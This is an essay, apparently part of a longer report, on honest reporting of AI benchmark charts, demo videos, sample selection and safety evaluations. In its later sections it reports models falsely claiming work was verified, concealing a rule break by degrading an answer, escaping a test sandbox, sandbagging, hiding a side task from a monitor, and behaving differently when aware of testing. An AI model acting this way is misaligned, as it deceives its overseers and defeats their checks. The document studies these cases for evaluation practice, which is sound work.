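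A chart in OpenAI's livestream launching GPT-5 in August 2025 had bars that did not match their labels. The labels gave scores on SWE-bench Verified of 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for the older o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o, but the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height. If the GPT-4o bar was to scale, GPT-5 appeared to score about 2.4 times as high as o3, when the true ratio was 1.08. The bar for GPT-5's score without extended reasoning, 52.8%, was also taller than the bar for o3's 69.1%.

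This may well have been a mistake. OpenAI's website had correct charts, and anyone who looked at the numbers on screen could see that the bars were wrong, so this would have been a poor way to deceive people. Another chart in the livestream hurt the company by mistakenly labelling GPT-5's rate of deception in coding tasks as 50.0%, when the figure on the website was 16.5%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the episode a "mega chart screwup".

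The explanation matters for judging OpenAI's honesty, but viewers who glanced at the first chart would still have been misled about GPT-5's lead. By the test used here, the chart was deceptive whether or not anyone intended it to be. OpenAI also needed to show a correction to the same audience, because many people who watch a livestream never read the accompanying web page.

### Whether a footnote is enough

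Many writers copied or rebuilt Anthropic's launch table, and some lost the distinction that its footnote asterisks were meant to preserve. The Decoder gave Fable 5 a score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which was Mythos 5's result. Fable 5 scored 80.0%, so the error was trivial. CodingFleet reported that Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 4.6 points on Terminal-Bench and included this lead among gaps that it called "a canyon". The actual lead was 0.9 points.

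Other writers took more care but had to guess at the missing scores. R&D World rebuilt the table with a column for each model. It put an asterisk where Fable 5 had no published score, to mean that the model effectively matched Mythos 5 unless a safeguard intervened. Anthropic's table had used an asterisk to mark the rows where Fable 5 did worse, so anyone who read both tables could easily have misread the symbol.

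The two approaches led to different estimates for Humanity's Last Exam. Mythos 5 scored 64.5% with tools, and R&D World implied with an asterisk that Fable 5 would do about as well. Chavez, in *Claude Fable 5*, estimated that it would score about the same as Opus 4.8, at 57.9%. When Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions. If those questions were about as hard as the rest and Opus 4.8 answered them, Fable 5's score would be 0.91 × 64.5 + 0.09 × 57.9, or about 63.9%. R&D World was probably closer, but Anthropic could have made these estimates unnecessary by testing the public model.

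These articles show which kind of note loss does the most harm, but there are too few of them to show how often notes get lost. One way to judge a note is to ask whether the table would still be true without it.

| What the company published | What a reader would believe without the note | Still true? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5: 83.4 (Codex CLI) | GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% | Yes |
| Fable 5 / Mythos 5: 88.0* | Fable 5 scored 88.0% | No, it scored 84.3% |
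| Maverick: 1,417, by an experimental chat version | The released Maverick scored 1,417 | No |
| Grok 4.5: no CursorBench score, with an explanation | Nothing about CursorBench | Yes |

A footnote is enough in the first and last cases, because a reader who misses it lacks some context but has not learned anything false. In the other two, the number belongs to a different model from the one the reader has in mind. The company should change the number or the heading, because anyone who missed a footnote would still be misled.

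Notes can also be inaccurate. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected its description of how it had graded BenchCAD, one of its benchmarks. For 16 days the documentation had described a grading change that the company had not yet applied to the published scores, which would have misled only those who read the note carefully.

### A proposed line for comparisons

Each column should give scores for one model variant, as available to the named customers. If safeguards pass some requests to another model, the lab should report the combined score and the share of attempts affected. A more capable variant belongs in its own column. If the lab has tested only that variant, it should write "not tested" in the public model's cell, because a blank or a dash could also mean that the safeguards blocked the whole test.

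The lab should choose the benchmarks before it sees the results. It should also keep every benchmark from its previous launch table, or explain beside the new table why it dropped any. If the lab claims the top score, it should state in the same sentence which group of models the claim covers.

The lab should test rival models with the same harness and the same amount of tuning as its own model. If it can't, it should print the rival's best available score, with the harness and source in the same table cell. When the lab reruns a rival's test and gets a lower score than the rival published, it should print both scores. Bars should start at zero and match their labels. An axis that starts above zero is acceptable for dots with error bars. An unusual scale needs a label on the axis.

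It is unacceptable to print one variant's score under another's name, even with a footnote, to leave out a test because the model did badly, or to publish a chart whose shapes contradict its numbers. A lab that publishes such a chart by mistake should correct it everywhere it appeared.

These requirements would make launch tables larger, and companies may reasonably say that few customers want to read 26 rows and several kinds of harness. They can publish a short table if its rows come from a list fixed in advance and its columns are accurate. Cutting rows this way removes detail without changing which model appears better, at least on average.

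Scores that include safeguards can also become outdated, because the company can adjust the safeguards at any time. Anthropic said at launch that it hoped to reduce false alarms, which would bring Fable 5's results closer to Mythos 5's. A lab should therefore print the test date beside such a score and repeat the test after a major adjustment.

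## Showing model outputs: samples, transcripts and demonstrations

Developers often publish a model's scores alongside examples of its work, such as a story it wrote, part of a conversation or a video of it using a computer. Readers may find an example more persuasive than a percentage, because they can judge the work for themselves. But a score estimates how often a model succeeds, while a genuine example proves only that it succeeded once. Readers tend to assume the example is typical anyway, because they don't see the attempts the developer threw away.

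### How many tries it took

Suppose one in ten of a model's stories is good enough to impress people. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 25 attempts produce at least one such story is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 92.8%. This is the same calculation as for pass@k, but here a person picks the best story, and readers see only that one.

| Share of outputs this good | 1 try | 5 tries | 25 tries | 100 tries |
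|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 96.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 41.0% | 92.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 63.4% |

Given 25 tries, a model that writes well half the time and one that writes well a tenth of the time will probably both produce a good sample. A reader who sees only those two samples can't tell which model is better, so the caption should give the number of tries.

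A report should also explain how the researcher chose the sample, because "25 tries" could mean two things. If she stopped at the first good story, and it was the 25th, the best estimate is that 4% of the model's stories are good, though anything from about 0.1% to 14% is plausible. If she generated 25 stories and picked her favourite, several of the others may have been nearly as good.

### GPT-2's labelled samples

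In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that continued whatever text a person gave it. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), included eight samples and gave the number of tries each one took. A news story about English-speaking unicorns took 10 tries, a homework answer on the American Civil War took 5, and a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy took 25. Three samples came from the first try, and the eight took 70 tries in total. OpenAI also left mistakes in the text, such as unicorns with four horns.

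OpenAI told readers that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half the outputs were reasonable, and on technical topics the model could do badly. In May 2019 the company released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model and setting, so that anyone could read unselected outputs.

The labels gave the number of tries for each prompt but not the number of prompts OpenAI had tried. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted that it had chosen the samples by hand, which it called "some meta-cherry-picking", though it believed they were not too unrepresentative. If one output in ten is good, a researcher who tries 30 prompts once each can expect about three good samples and could truthfully label each one "first try".

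### The Gemini demonstration video

In December 2023, Google released its best-known demonstration of Gemini, a model that handles images as well as text. In the video, a person speaks, draws and moves objects around a table, and Gemini seems to watch and answer immediately. Google later confirmed that its staff had instead given the model still images from the footage and typed prompts, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

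Google published many of the real prompts at the same time as the video, in *How it's Made* (2023), an article by Alexander Chen, one of its creative directors.

| What viewers saw | What Google gave the model |
|---|---|
| A hand silently makes three gestures, and Gemini names the game | All three gestures together, with the hint that it was a game |
| Someone asks if sketches of the Sun, Saturn and Earth are in the right order | The question, plus advice to consider the distance from the Sun |
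| Gemini follows a ball under three moving cups | Still images and two worked examples of tracking a swap |
| Gemini invents a geography game | The rules of the game and an example round |

Gemini may have needed the extra help. When Chen showed it the fist by itself, it described a person knocking on a wooden door. He also wrote that Gemini did not always get the cup game right.

The video's description did disclose that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity", as quoted in The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023). This was adequate disclosure of the cut pauses and shortened answers. But it did not mention the still images, the typed prompts or the hints, and a viewer who read it could reasonably have assumed that Google had listed all its edits. The description also linked to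 Chen's article, but TechCrunch pointed out that viewers had to click "more" to see the link.

Google defended the video. Vinyals said that all the prompts and outputs were real, "shortened for brevity", and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called it "completely real" (Robison, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, 2023). Gemini did produce the answers, and a company determined to hide its methods would probably not have published the prompts. But shortening a prompt, unlike shortening an answer, can change the task that viewers think the model solved. The video left out the hint that the gestures were a game, which made the task look much harder than it was.

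After the criticism, Vinyals showed Gemini answering the question about the planets without the advice about the Sun. According to TechCrunch, an earlier prompt had told it that it was an expert on planets and should consider the sequence of objects. Gemini may therefore have been nearly as capable as the original scene suggested, but the exchange in that scene had not taken place.

TechCrunch thought nobody would have objected if the video had opened with a label describing it as "a stylized representation of interactions our researchers tested". Viewers would then have treated it as an illustration. Because it lacked that label, the video was deceptive by the test used here, whatever Google intended.

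### A Pokémon game in time-lapse

In June 2026, Anthropic's launch page for Claude Fable 5 included a video of the model playing the adventure game Pokémon FireRed. According to the caption, the video is a time-lapse of the whole game, and the model received only raw screenshots, with "no maps, navigation aids, or extra game-state information". Viewers can therefore tell that the video is sped up and what help the model had, which the Gemini video did not disclose.

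One complete playthrough is enough to prove Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 had beaten the game. The caption doesn't give the number of attempts, the playing time or the speed of the video, so viewers can't tell how reliably the model would beat it again. Even a success on the first attempt would be weak evidence of reliability, because a model that finishes only one run in 20 could still succeed on its first.

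The number of attempts matters more for the caption's other claim, that earlier Claude models needed a complex harness to play. If Fable 5 had 20 attempts without the extra tools and an older model had only two, the comparison would be unfair. A fuller caption could read as follows, using made-up numbers for illustration: "This was the only complete game in three attempts. It shows 90 hours of play in nine minutes, and nobody intervened during the game."

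### Editing videos and transcripts

Most published transcripts and videos need some editing. The table sorts common edits into the three categories proposed earlier.

| Edit | Acceptable without notice | Acceptable if disclosed beside the output | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming | Removing the time before the first prompt | Cutting the middle, with a mark at each cut | Cutting a failure so that the model seems to succeed at once |
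| Speeding up | Never | Stating the speed or the real duration | Speeding up only one of two models in a comparison |
| Redacting private or dangerous details | Never | Putting a labelled placeholder in each gap | Redacting the model's mistake |
| Correcting typing errors | Only those made while copying the transcript | Correcting the user's errors | Correcting the model's errors |
| Joining separate sessions | Never | Marking every join | Presenting several sessions as one |
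| Rewriting prompts | Never | Paraphrasing, with the real prompt on the same page | Leaving out hints or examples |
| Replacing reasoning with a summary | Never | Labelling the summary and naming who or what wrote it | Presenting it as the model's own words |

Correcting a user's spelling is worth disclosing, because the model answered the misspelt prompt and might have answered a corrected one differently. A transcript joined from several sessions is like a picture that combines cells from several microscope fields, which journals accept if the author marks the joins.

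Anthropic followed most of these rules in its June 2026 technical documentation for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To show where the model fell short of human researchers, it published five excerpts from a sample of 886 day-to-day uses. In one, a user asked Mythos 5 to rebuild a revenue report. The model replied that it had verified the new version "end-to-end", but it had run only preliminary checks, and the report failed as soon as the user ran it.

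Anthropic explained that it had used Claude to search the transcripts for problems, grouped similar ones, and picked examples that were severe, representative, varied and easy to understand. Beside the revenue excerpt, it printed "16/886", or 1.8%, as the frequency of the model's false reports that work was done or verified. The largest of the five groups had 41 cases and the smallest had three. Anthropic marked its cuts and numbered the turns, so readers can see that 14 turns are missing between the user's request and the model's false claim.

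The redactions in another excerpt are equally careful. Mythos 5 reported that a software release was healthy because it was watching for one type of error while thousands of another type accumulated. Anthropic replaced the names of the error types with "[Error 1]" and "[Error 2]", which hides the details but keeps the distinction a reader needs. Its April documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, was less helpful. In one example, a tutorial by the model "states [redacted]", and the model later concedes that the claim was wrong. Anthropic may have had a good commercial reason to hide the claim, but readers have to trust its judgement that the error was serious.

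The June excerpts have two weaknesses as evidence. Anthropic gave no estimate of how many problems Claude had missed or wrongly flagged, so the true rates could be higher or lower. It also gave no rates for human engineers, who sometimes claim to have tested things they haven't. The excerpts therefore prove that the model makes these mistakes, but not that it makes them more often than human engineers do.

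The same document describes a good method for finding typical examples. An AI grader scored internal sessions by the value of the work, and Anthropic chose sessions near the median, which gave staff much less room to pick their favourites. But Anthropic published only summaries of these sessions, so readers can't check the model's work as they can with the excerpts of its failures.

### Summaries of a model's reasoning

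Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. People often quote this reasoning to explain why a model did something, but the quoted text may not be the model's own words. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, customers can read only a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that these summaries are about a fifth as long as the full reasoning and sometimes leave out important parts, and that OpenAI also shows only summaries.

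If a model's reasoning included a plan to hide a mistake and a summary of that reasoning left out the plan, a reader would conclude that the mistake was innocent. A summary may also make confused reasoning look orderly. An outside researcher who quotes a summary should therefore label it as one and avoid drawing conclusions from what it leaves out.

Even the original reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. When authors use reasoning as evidence, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that they test whether it represents the model's decision process and report the result. One test is to alter a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

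Developers can quote a model's original output, as Anthropic did in its April documentation. In one passage, Claude Mythos Preview becomes convinced that Anthropic's software rejects two user messages in a row, citing a rule it recalls from the software's documentation. A test then showed that the software accepts them. Anthropic marked six cuts in this short passage but did not state how much it had removed. If a missing part expressed doubt, restoring it would make the model look less overconfident. Stating the number of words removed would give readers some idea of what they were missing, and an outside reviewer could check the whole passage.

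### When a rare output is the right one to show

A dangerous failure can be worth publishing even if it happens only once in a million sessions, because the purpose is to show that it can happen. In April 2026, Anthropic described cases where early versions of Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to conceal it. In one, the model obtained the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method, then planned in its reasoning to make its final answer less accurate so that nobody would notice.

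Anthropic reported that such cases occurred in less than 0.001% of interactions in internal testing. Its automated monitoring had found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic found no clear cases in the final version, but warned that the rate might be higher in other kinds of use.

Readers need the example to understand what went wrong, and the frequency, "less than 0.001%", so that they don't assume the model did this routinely. They also need to know how heavily people use the model, because a failure that occurs in one session in a million will happen about ten times a day if there are ten million daily sessions.

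A report of no failures needs the number of sessions searched. If an evaluator finds none in n independent sessions, the true rate p could still be as high as the value at which that result would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n.

Finding no failures in 100,000 sessions is compatible with a failure rate of about one in 33,000, assuming the evaluator's method would have caught every failure.

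The prompt matters as much for a dangerous output as for an impressive one. Anthropic reported that an early version of the model had escaped from a secured test computer, but also that it had been instructed to try. The model then posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. An article that mentioned the escape but not the instruction would mislead readers as the Gemini video did, but by exaggerating the model's danger rather than its skill.

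*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises the use of striking examples as evidence that AI systems are scheming. It compares this research with the attempts to teach apes language, which it argues failed because of researcher bias, a lack of rigour and unclear standards of evidence. It urges researchers to rely less on anecdotes and to use control conditions.

This objection is strong when someone uses a transcript to show a motive. Suppose a model deletes a log file in 3 of 1,000 runs in which it has broken a rule, and also in 3 of 1,000 runs in which it hasn't. There is then little reason to call the deletion a cover-up, although any one of the transcripts might look like one. The objection is weaker when the transcript only needs to show that the model can delete the file. A developer can publish such an incident promptly, as long as it says that it hasn't yet tested why the model did it.

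### A proposed line for outputs

The caption of a published output should name the exact model and state the number of prompts and attempts, how the output was chosen, and any help the model received. For example, it could include "Best of 25 stories from five prompts, chosen by our staff". The exact model matters because quotations are easily misattributed. The day after Anthropic published its April documentation, it removed a quote attributed to Claude Mythos Preview that had come from Claude Opus 4.6.

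A developer that calls an output typical should have chosen it at random or for a score near the median, using a rule fixed in advance. A developer that shows a model's best output should put a few random ones beside it or state how often the model does as well. Developers should report a rare failure as a count, such as "3 cases in 20,000 sessions", with the model version, the kind of use and the method of detection.

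Edits should follow the table above. In a video, the note should appear on screen, because people share clips without the description. The developer should keep the complete original in the raw record. Presenting a selected output as typical is unacceptable, and so is presenting a staged exchange as real, even if a linked article explains how the developer made it.

Staff who have used a new model for weeks without counting their tries can still publish a striking output with the caption "Chosen by staff from several weeks of use; tries not counted", provided they claim only that the model can do this. Anthropic did something similar in its April documentation, which has a section of outputs introduced as ones that employees had found striking, revealing or amusing.

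Few viewers of the Gemini video had experience with a model that could handle images, so they had no way to tell which parts Google had staged. Marketing teams may object that a demonstration is an advertisement and that viewers expect some polish, but viewers can discount the polish only when they know the product, as they can with a photograph of a hamburger. A company can still show what a future product might look like if it puts the word "illustration" on the screen.

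## Reporting safety tests, where a low score can be the convenient one

Developers also test whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, and whether it misbehaves when it works alone. If a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities, its developer may have to add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release. The developer may therefore prefer a low score, and can produce one by reversing the steps that can inflate the scores in a launch table.

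| Step | To make a model look capable | To make it look harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Report the best of many | Stop after a few |
| Harness | Tune it carefully | Use a basic one |
| Safeguards | Turn them off | Leave them on |
| Regrading | Review only the failures | Review only the successes |

A developer can also gain from a high score, because dangerous capabilities can make a model look impressive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what its Mythos models could do. On one launch page in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model, and that safeguards stopped Claude Fable 5 from making any progress on cyber tasks. Both statements suited the company, so readers can't assume that developers understate danger.

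### Giving the model a fair chance to succeed

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, tools, more attempts or extra training. If a developer does this badly, the test score may understate what an attacker could get the model to do.

If a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who can tell whether the attack worked can keep trying, and has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A score for "any of 50 attempts" may therefore be the realistic figure in a safety test, though it would mislead most customers in a launch table.

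The prompt can affect the score just as much. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could complete a harmful side task without alerting a second model that monitored it. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, the success rate was close to zero. Anthropic then used an automated search to find an addition to the prompt that kept the side task out of Mythos 5's written reasoning, and the rate rose to 9.2%. Anthropic published both results and explained that the first understated Mythos 5's ability.

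A model that refuses a task also scores zero, even if it could do the task. Developers therefore test "helpful-only" versions, which they have trained not to refuse. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for many of its biological and chemical weapons tests. The company disclosed that it had not directly compared this version with the final model, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be similar.

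Anthropic also looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It had another model score 2,440 test transcripts, and a researcher reviewed the nine that scored above a set level. In two of them, the helpful-only model had decided not to try too hard to make DNA sequences evade safety screening. In six, it had considered refusing but went ahead, and in the last, the model had declined to game a benchmark. Anthropic did not estimate how many cases the grader had missed, which limits how reassuring the small number of flagged transcripts is.

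METR did make such an estimate when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier trial. The monitor flagged seven of the new model's runs, which human reviewers judged to be false alarms.

METR's report is a good example of showing that a model had a fair chance. The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR had given the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Two other harnesses seemed to do worse, though METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks. When METR excluded seven faulty tasks and counted cheating runs as successes, the horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. This did not change METR's conclusion, because it considered even 20 hours too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing.

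METR had found the faulty tasks by examining only failed runs, a procedure it called highly biased. That bias would be a reason to reject the new score in a launch table, but it is useful in a safety test because it raises the estimated danger and shows whether the model would still look safe. METR also relied on OpenAI's unverified assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

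METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate long research projects. It added that these tasks could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities, and that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. The executive summary of Anthropic's technical documentation mentions only that METR's testing was consistent with the company's own conclusion. That is true, but someone who read only the summary would think the outside evidence was stronger than it was.

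### The STREAM standard

Readers can judge elicitation only if the developer describes it. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. They argued that reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of the tests. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade reports.

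Two months later, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' model reports with the STREAM standard. The reports dated from that spring, before STREAM existed, so the comparison is a baseline and can't show whether developers have since followed the standard.

A reporting standard can't fix a weak test. A developer that writes "one attempt per question, no tools, normal refusals left on" has described its elicitation clearly, but a low score is still weak evidence of what the model could do. The first version of STREAM also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so it leaves out cyberattacks and misbehaviour.

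### What Fable 5's blocked tests support

The claim that Fable 5 made no progress on cyber tasks came with a graph. Anthropic explained in the caption that it had run the model in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. It also said the tests involved no attempts to evade the safeguards.

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in attacking part of the Chrome browser. According to the technical documentation, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on this test, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic gave no ExploitBench score for Fable 5 because it reported cyber scores only for Mythos 5 with the safeguards off.

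These results answer one of several questions that a reader might have.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| What can the underlying model do? | Mythos 5, without safeguards, produced a working attack in 88.4% of attempts on a Firefox test |
| What can a user do when Opus 4.8 takes over? | Roughly what Opus 4.8 can do, which was 8.8% on the same test |
| What happens when the safeguards block direct requests? | Fable 5 makes no progress |
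| What could a skilled attacker get from Fable 5? | The blocked tests don't show this |

The blocked tests are therefore evidence that the safeguards detect undisguised cyberattacks. They don't show that the model can't carry out such attacks, or apply to Anthropic's own apps, where Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests.

On the last question, Anthropic published separate evidence, including interim findings from UK AISI. Within a few hours, UK AISI's testers found a way to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole long task. Another outside tester had found that Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single requests, even when the tester used 30 public methods of evading safeguards. The two findings are compatible because UK AISI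 developed its own method.

Anthropic also reported that about 100,000 attempts in a public competition had produced no universal method of evasion and only two that worked on particular tasks. This is indirect evidence about Fable 5, because the contestants attacked similar safeguards on Opus 4.8.

Anthropic put both conditions in the caption below the graph, where readers were likely to see them. But it wrote in the main text that the safeguards "prevent Fable from making any progress on these tasks", which is too broad without the caption. Adding "when users ask directly and the system blocks the request" would have fixed the sentence.

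### When the model says it is being tested

A safety test can give a falsely low score if the model recognises that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 noticed that a patient was about to receive ten times the normal dose of a drug. In its reasoning, it called the situation "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be. It may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

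Evaluators have to decide how to count transcripts in which the model mentions a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 of 400 such transcripts and in 30 of 600 others. The misbehavior rate is 3.4% if the evaluator keeps all 1,000 transcripts and 5.0% if the evaluator drops the 400.

Dropping transcripts in which the model mentions being tested can remove the most important tests, even though it looks like the stricter choice. Anthropic found that signs of awareness increased as scenarios became more suspicious, and some of its most suspicious scenarios were also extreme, such as asking the model to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. The remaining transcripts may have the same problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

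It is better to keep every transcript and report the two groups separately. Anthropic partly did this in June. It measured awareness in four ways: two kinds of analysis of the model's internal activity, a follow-up question about how likely the situation was to be a test, and a count of how often the model raised the possibility unprompted. The first three all showed high rates of awareness, but they agreed only weakly on which transcripts showed it.

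Anthropic then tried to measure how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. In 200 scenarios, it suppressed three patterns of the model's internal activity associated with being tested. Suppressing one of them made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. However, suppressing unrelated control patterns had effects on misbehaviour of "comparable or smaller magnitude", so the experiment is only weak evidence of how much awareness matters.

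By November the problem had grown. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. On Anthropic's scale, a 6 means awareness was connected to a specific choice the model made. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour.

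Readers need that estimate because the overall rate can understate how often the model misbehaves outside tests. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of all transcripts, but none in the 43% where the model was aware of being tested. The rate in the other 57% is 1%/0.57, or about 1.75%. If the scenarios were similar in both groups, the model's rate outside tests might be nearly twice the published one. If the scenarios in the aware group were more tempting, it could be much higher.

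METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage in March and said its main disagreement with the company was about how a model's awareness of being tested might have affected the alignment tests. Such awareness can also raise a danger score. For example, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 helped with a DNA task, and part of its stated justification was that it seemed to be in an evaluation.

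### Who may edit an outside evaluator's findings

Outside evaluators can check whether a developer has arranged a convenient score, but they depend on the developer for access. METR disclosed at the top of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. In September, METR (2026) wrote that it had drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, that Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and that METR had signed off on the final version. It published the same note with its summaries for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Its June summary for Mythos 5 has no such note, so readers can't tell what the terms were.

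Evaluators have good reasons to let developers see a report before publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. If evaluators could publish everything they saw, developers would probably show them less. METR also considers it reasonable for a developer to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal trade secrets. A developer may also spot a real mistake in the report.

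METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions or tone. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it said readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Disclosing these rights lets readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't tell them what the developer changed. In another review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed both. They wrote that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and that its feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but didn't change any of their conclusions.

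Even an accurate note about editing rights can't reveal a report that was never published. Suppose evaluators write ten reports, three of them unfavourable, and the developers block two of the three. The public sees seven favourable reports and one unfavourable one, each with an accurate note. Readers couldn't detect this selective reporting from the eight reports.

Redactions can also hide the evidence behind a report's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose this and describe which important evidence was missing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible so that outsiders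 can judge the evaluators too, since a developer could otherwise hire a friendly evaluator without anyone knowing.

Access can still produce findings the public would not otherwise get. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement could be literally true and still leave readers thinking the company was further from doubling its speed than it was. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

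Developers have accepted stricter terms before. For METR's May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but "had no editorial control", according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

### A proposed line for safety tests

A developer should list the model variant, the safeguards in place and the number of attempts beside every safety score. It should report the underlying model's capabilities separately from the public version's behavior, and include any results from people who tried to evade the safeguards.

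Before claiming that a model can't do something, a developer should test the model without refusals, try more than one harness, and add attempts and tokens until they stop helping. It should also check both failures and successes for grading errors. Otherwise, it should report only what happened, as in "no success in ten attempts with a basic harness".

The developer should include transcripts in which the model recognises that it is being tested in the total, and should also report their number and their rate of misbehaviour separately. It should also report any experiments on how this awareness changes behaviour, including those that found no clear effect.

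A developer may ask an outside evaluator to remove confidential details or correct errors, but the evaluator should control the conclusions. The report should state who could edit or block it, what they changed and whether any conclusion depends on redacted evidence. The two parties should announce the evaluation before it begins, so that people will notice if no report appears.

It is unacceptable to present a blocked model's score as a measure of its ability, to stop testing because the score is conveniently low, or to publish a conclusion under an evaluator's name without the evaluator's approval.

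Describing elicitation in detail could help attackers. A developer can report how much effort it put into elicitation and what effect that had without publishing the exact methods. Anthropic, for example, described its stealth prompt without printing it. The developer can then show the withheld details to an outside evaluator.

Developers may also object that the proposal puts thorough developers at a disadvantage, since whoever searches hardest will find the most danger. If one developer reports no successes in ten attempts and another reports two in 5,000, the first model may look safer in a headline. But no successes in ten attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%, while the second developer has good evidence that its model's rate is below 0.2%. Readers can see the difference only if both developers report the number of attempts.

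## Keeping records, disclosing changes and judging a disputed result

Most of the rules proposed so far work only if the lab can later show what it did. For instance, a promise to remove every run with the same server fault is hard to check once the lab has deleted the server logs. The table lists what the hypothetical lab should keep so that others can check its score of 70.0% on 500 coding tasks.

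| Record | What it contains | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Tasks, number of runs, harness, grader and exclusion rules, dated before the first run | Whether the lab changed its method after seeing scores |
| Run log | Every run, including failed and discarded ones, with prompts, outputs and settings | Whether the lab chose among several results |
| Exclusion log | Each dropped task or run, with the reason, the date and who decided | Whether the lab kept other runs with the same fault |
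| Version list | The exact model variant, safeguards, harness, task set and grader | Whether two scores come from the same test |
| Grading history | Old and new marks, with the reason for each change | Whether the corrections favoured one model |
| Source list | The runs and the calculation behind each published number | Whether each number describes the right result |

Limited storage is rarely a good excuse for incomplete records. The text of the lab's 2,500 attempts would take up roughly four gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

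### Real numbers in the wrong place

A lab that saves everything can still publish the wrong number, so it needs the source list. The risk is growing as AI agents run experiments and write up the results themselves. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 research problems and wrote a paper on each problem. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for research integrity.

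To find out whether the agents had invented their results, the researchers compared 256 numbers from 18 papers with the agents' own files. They set aside 45 that were not results and traced 158 to the correct source. Of the 53 unsupported numbers that remained, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only six were missing. The sample deliberately included many numbers that had already passed an automatic check. After the researchers corrected for this, 81% of the unsupported numbers came from the wrong experiment, measure or run.

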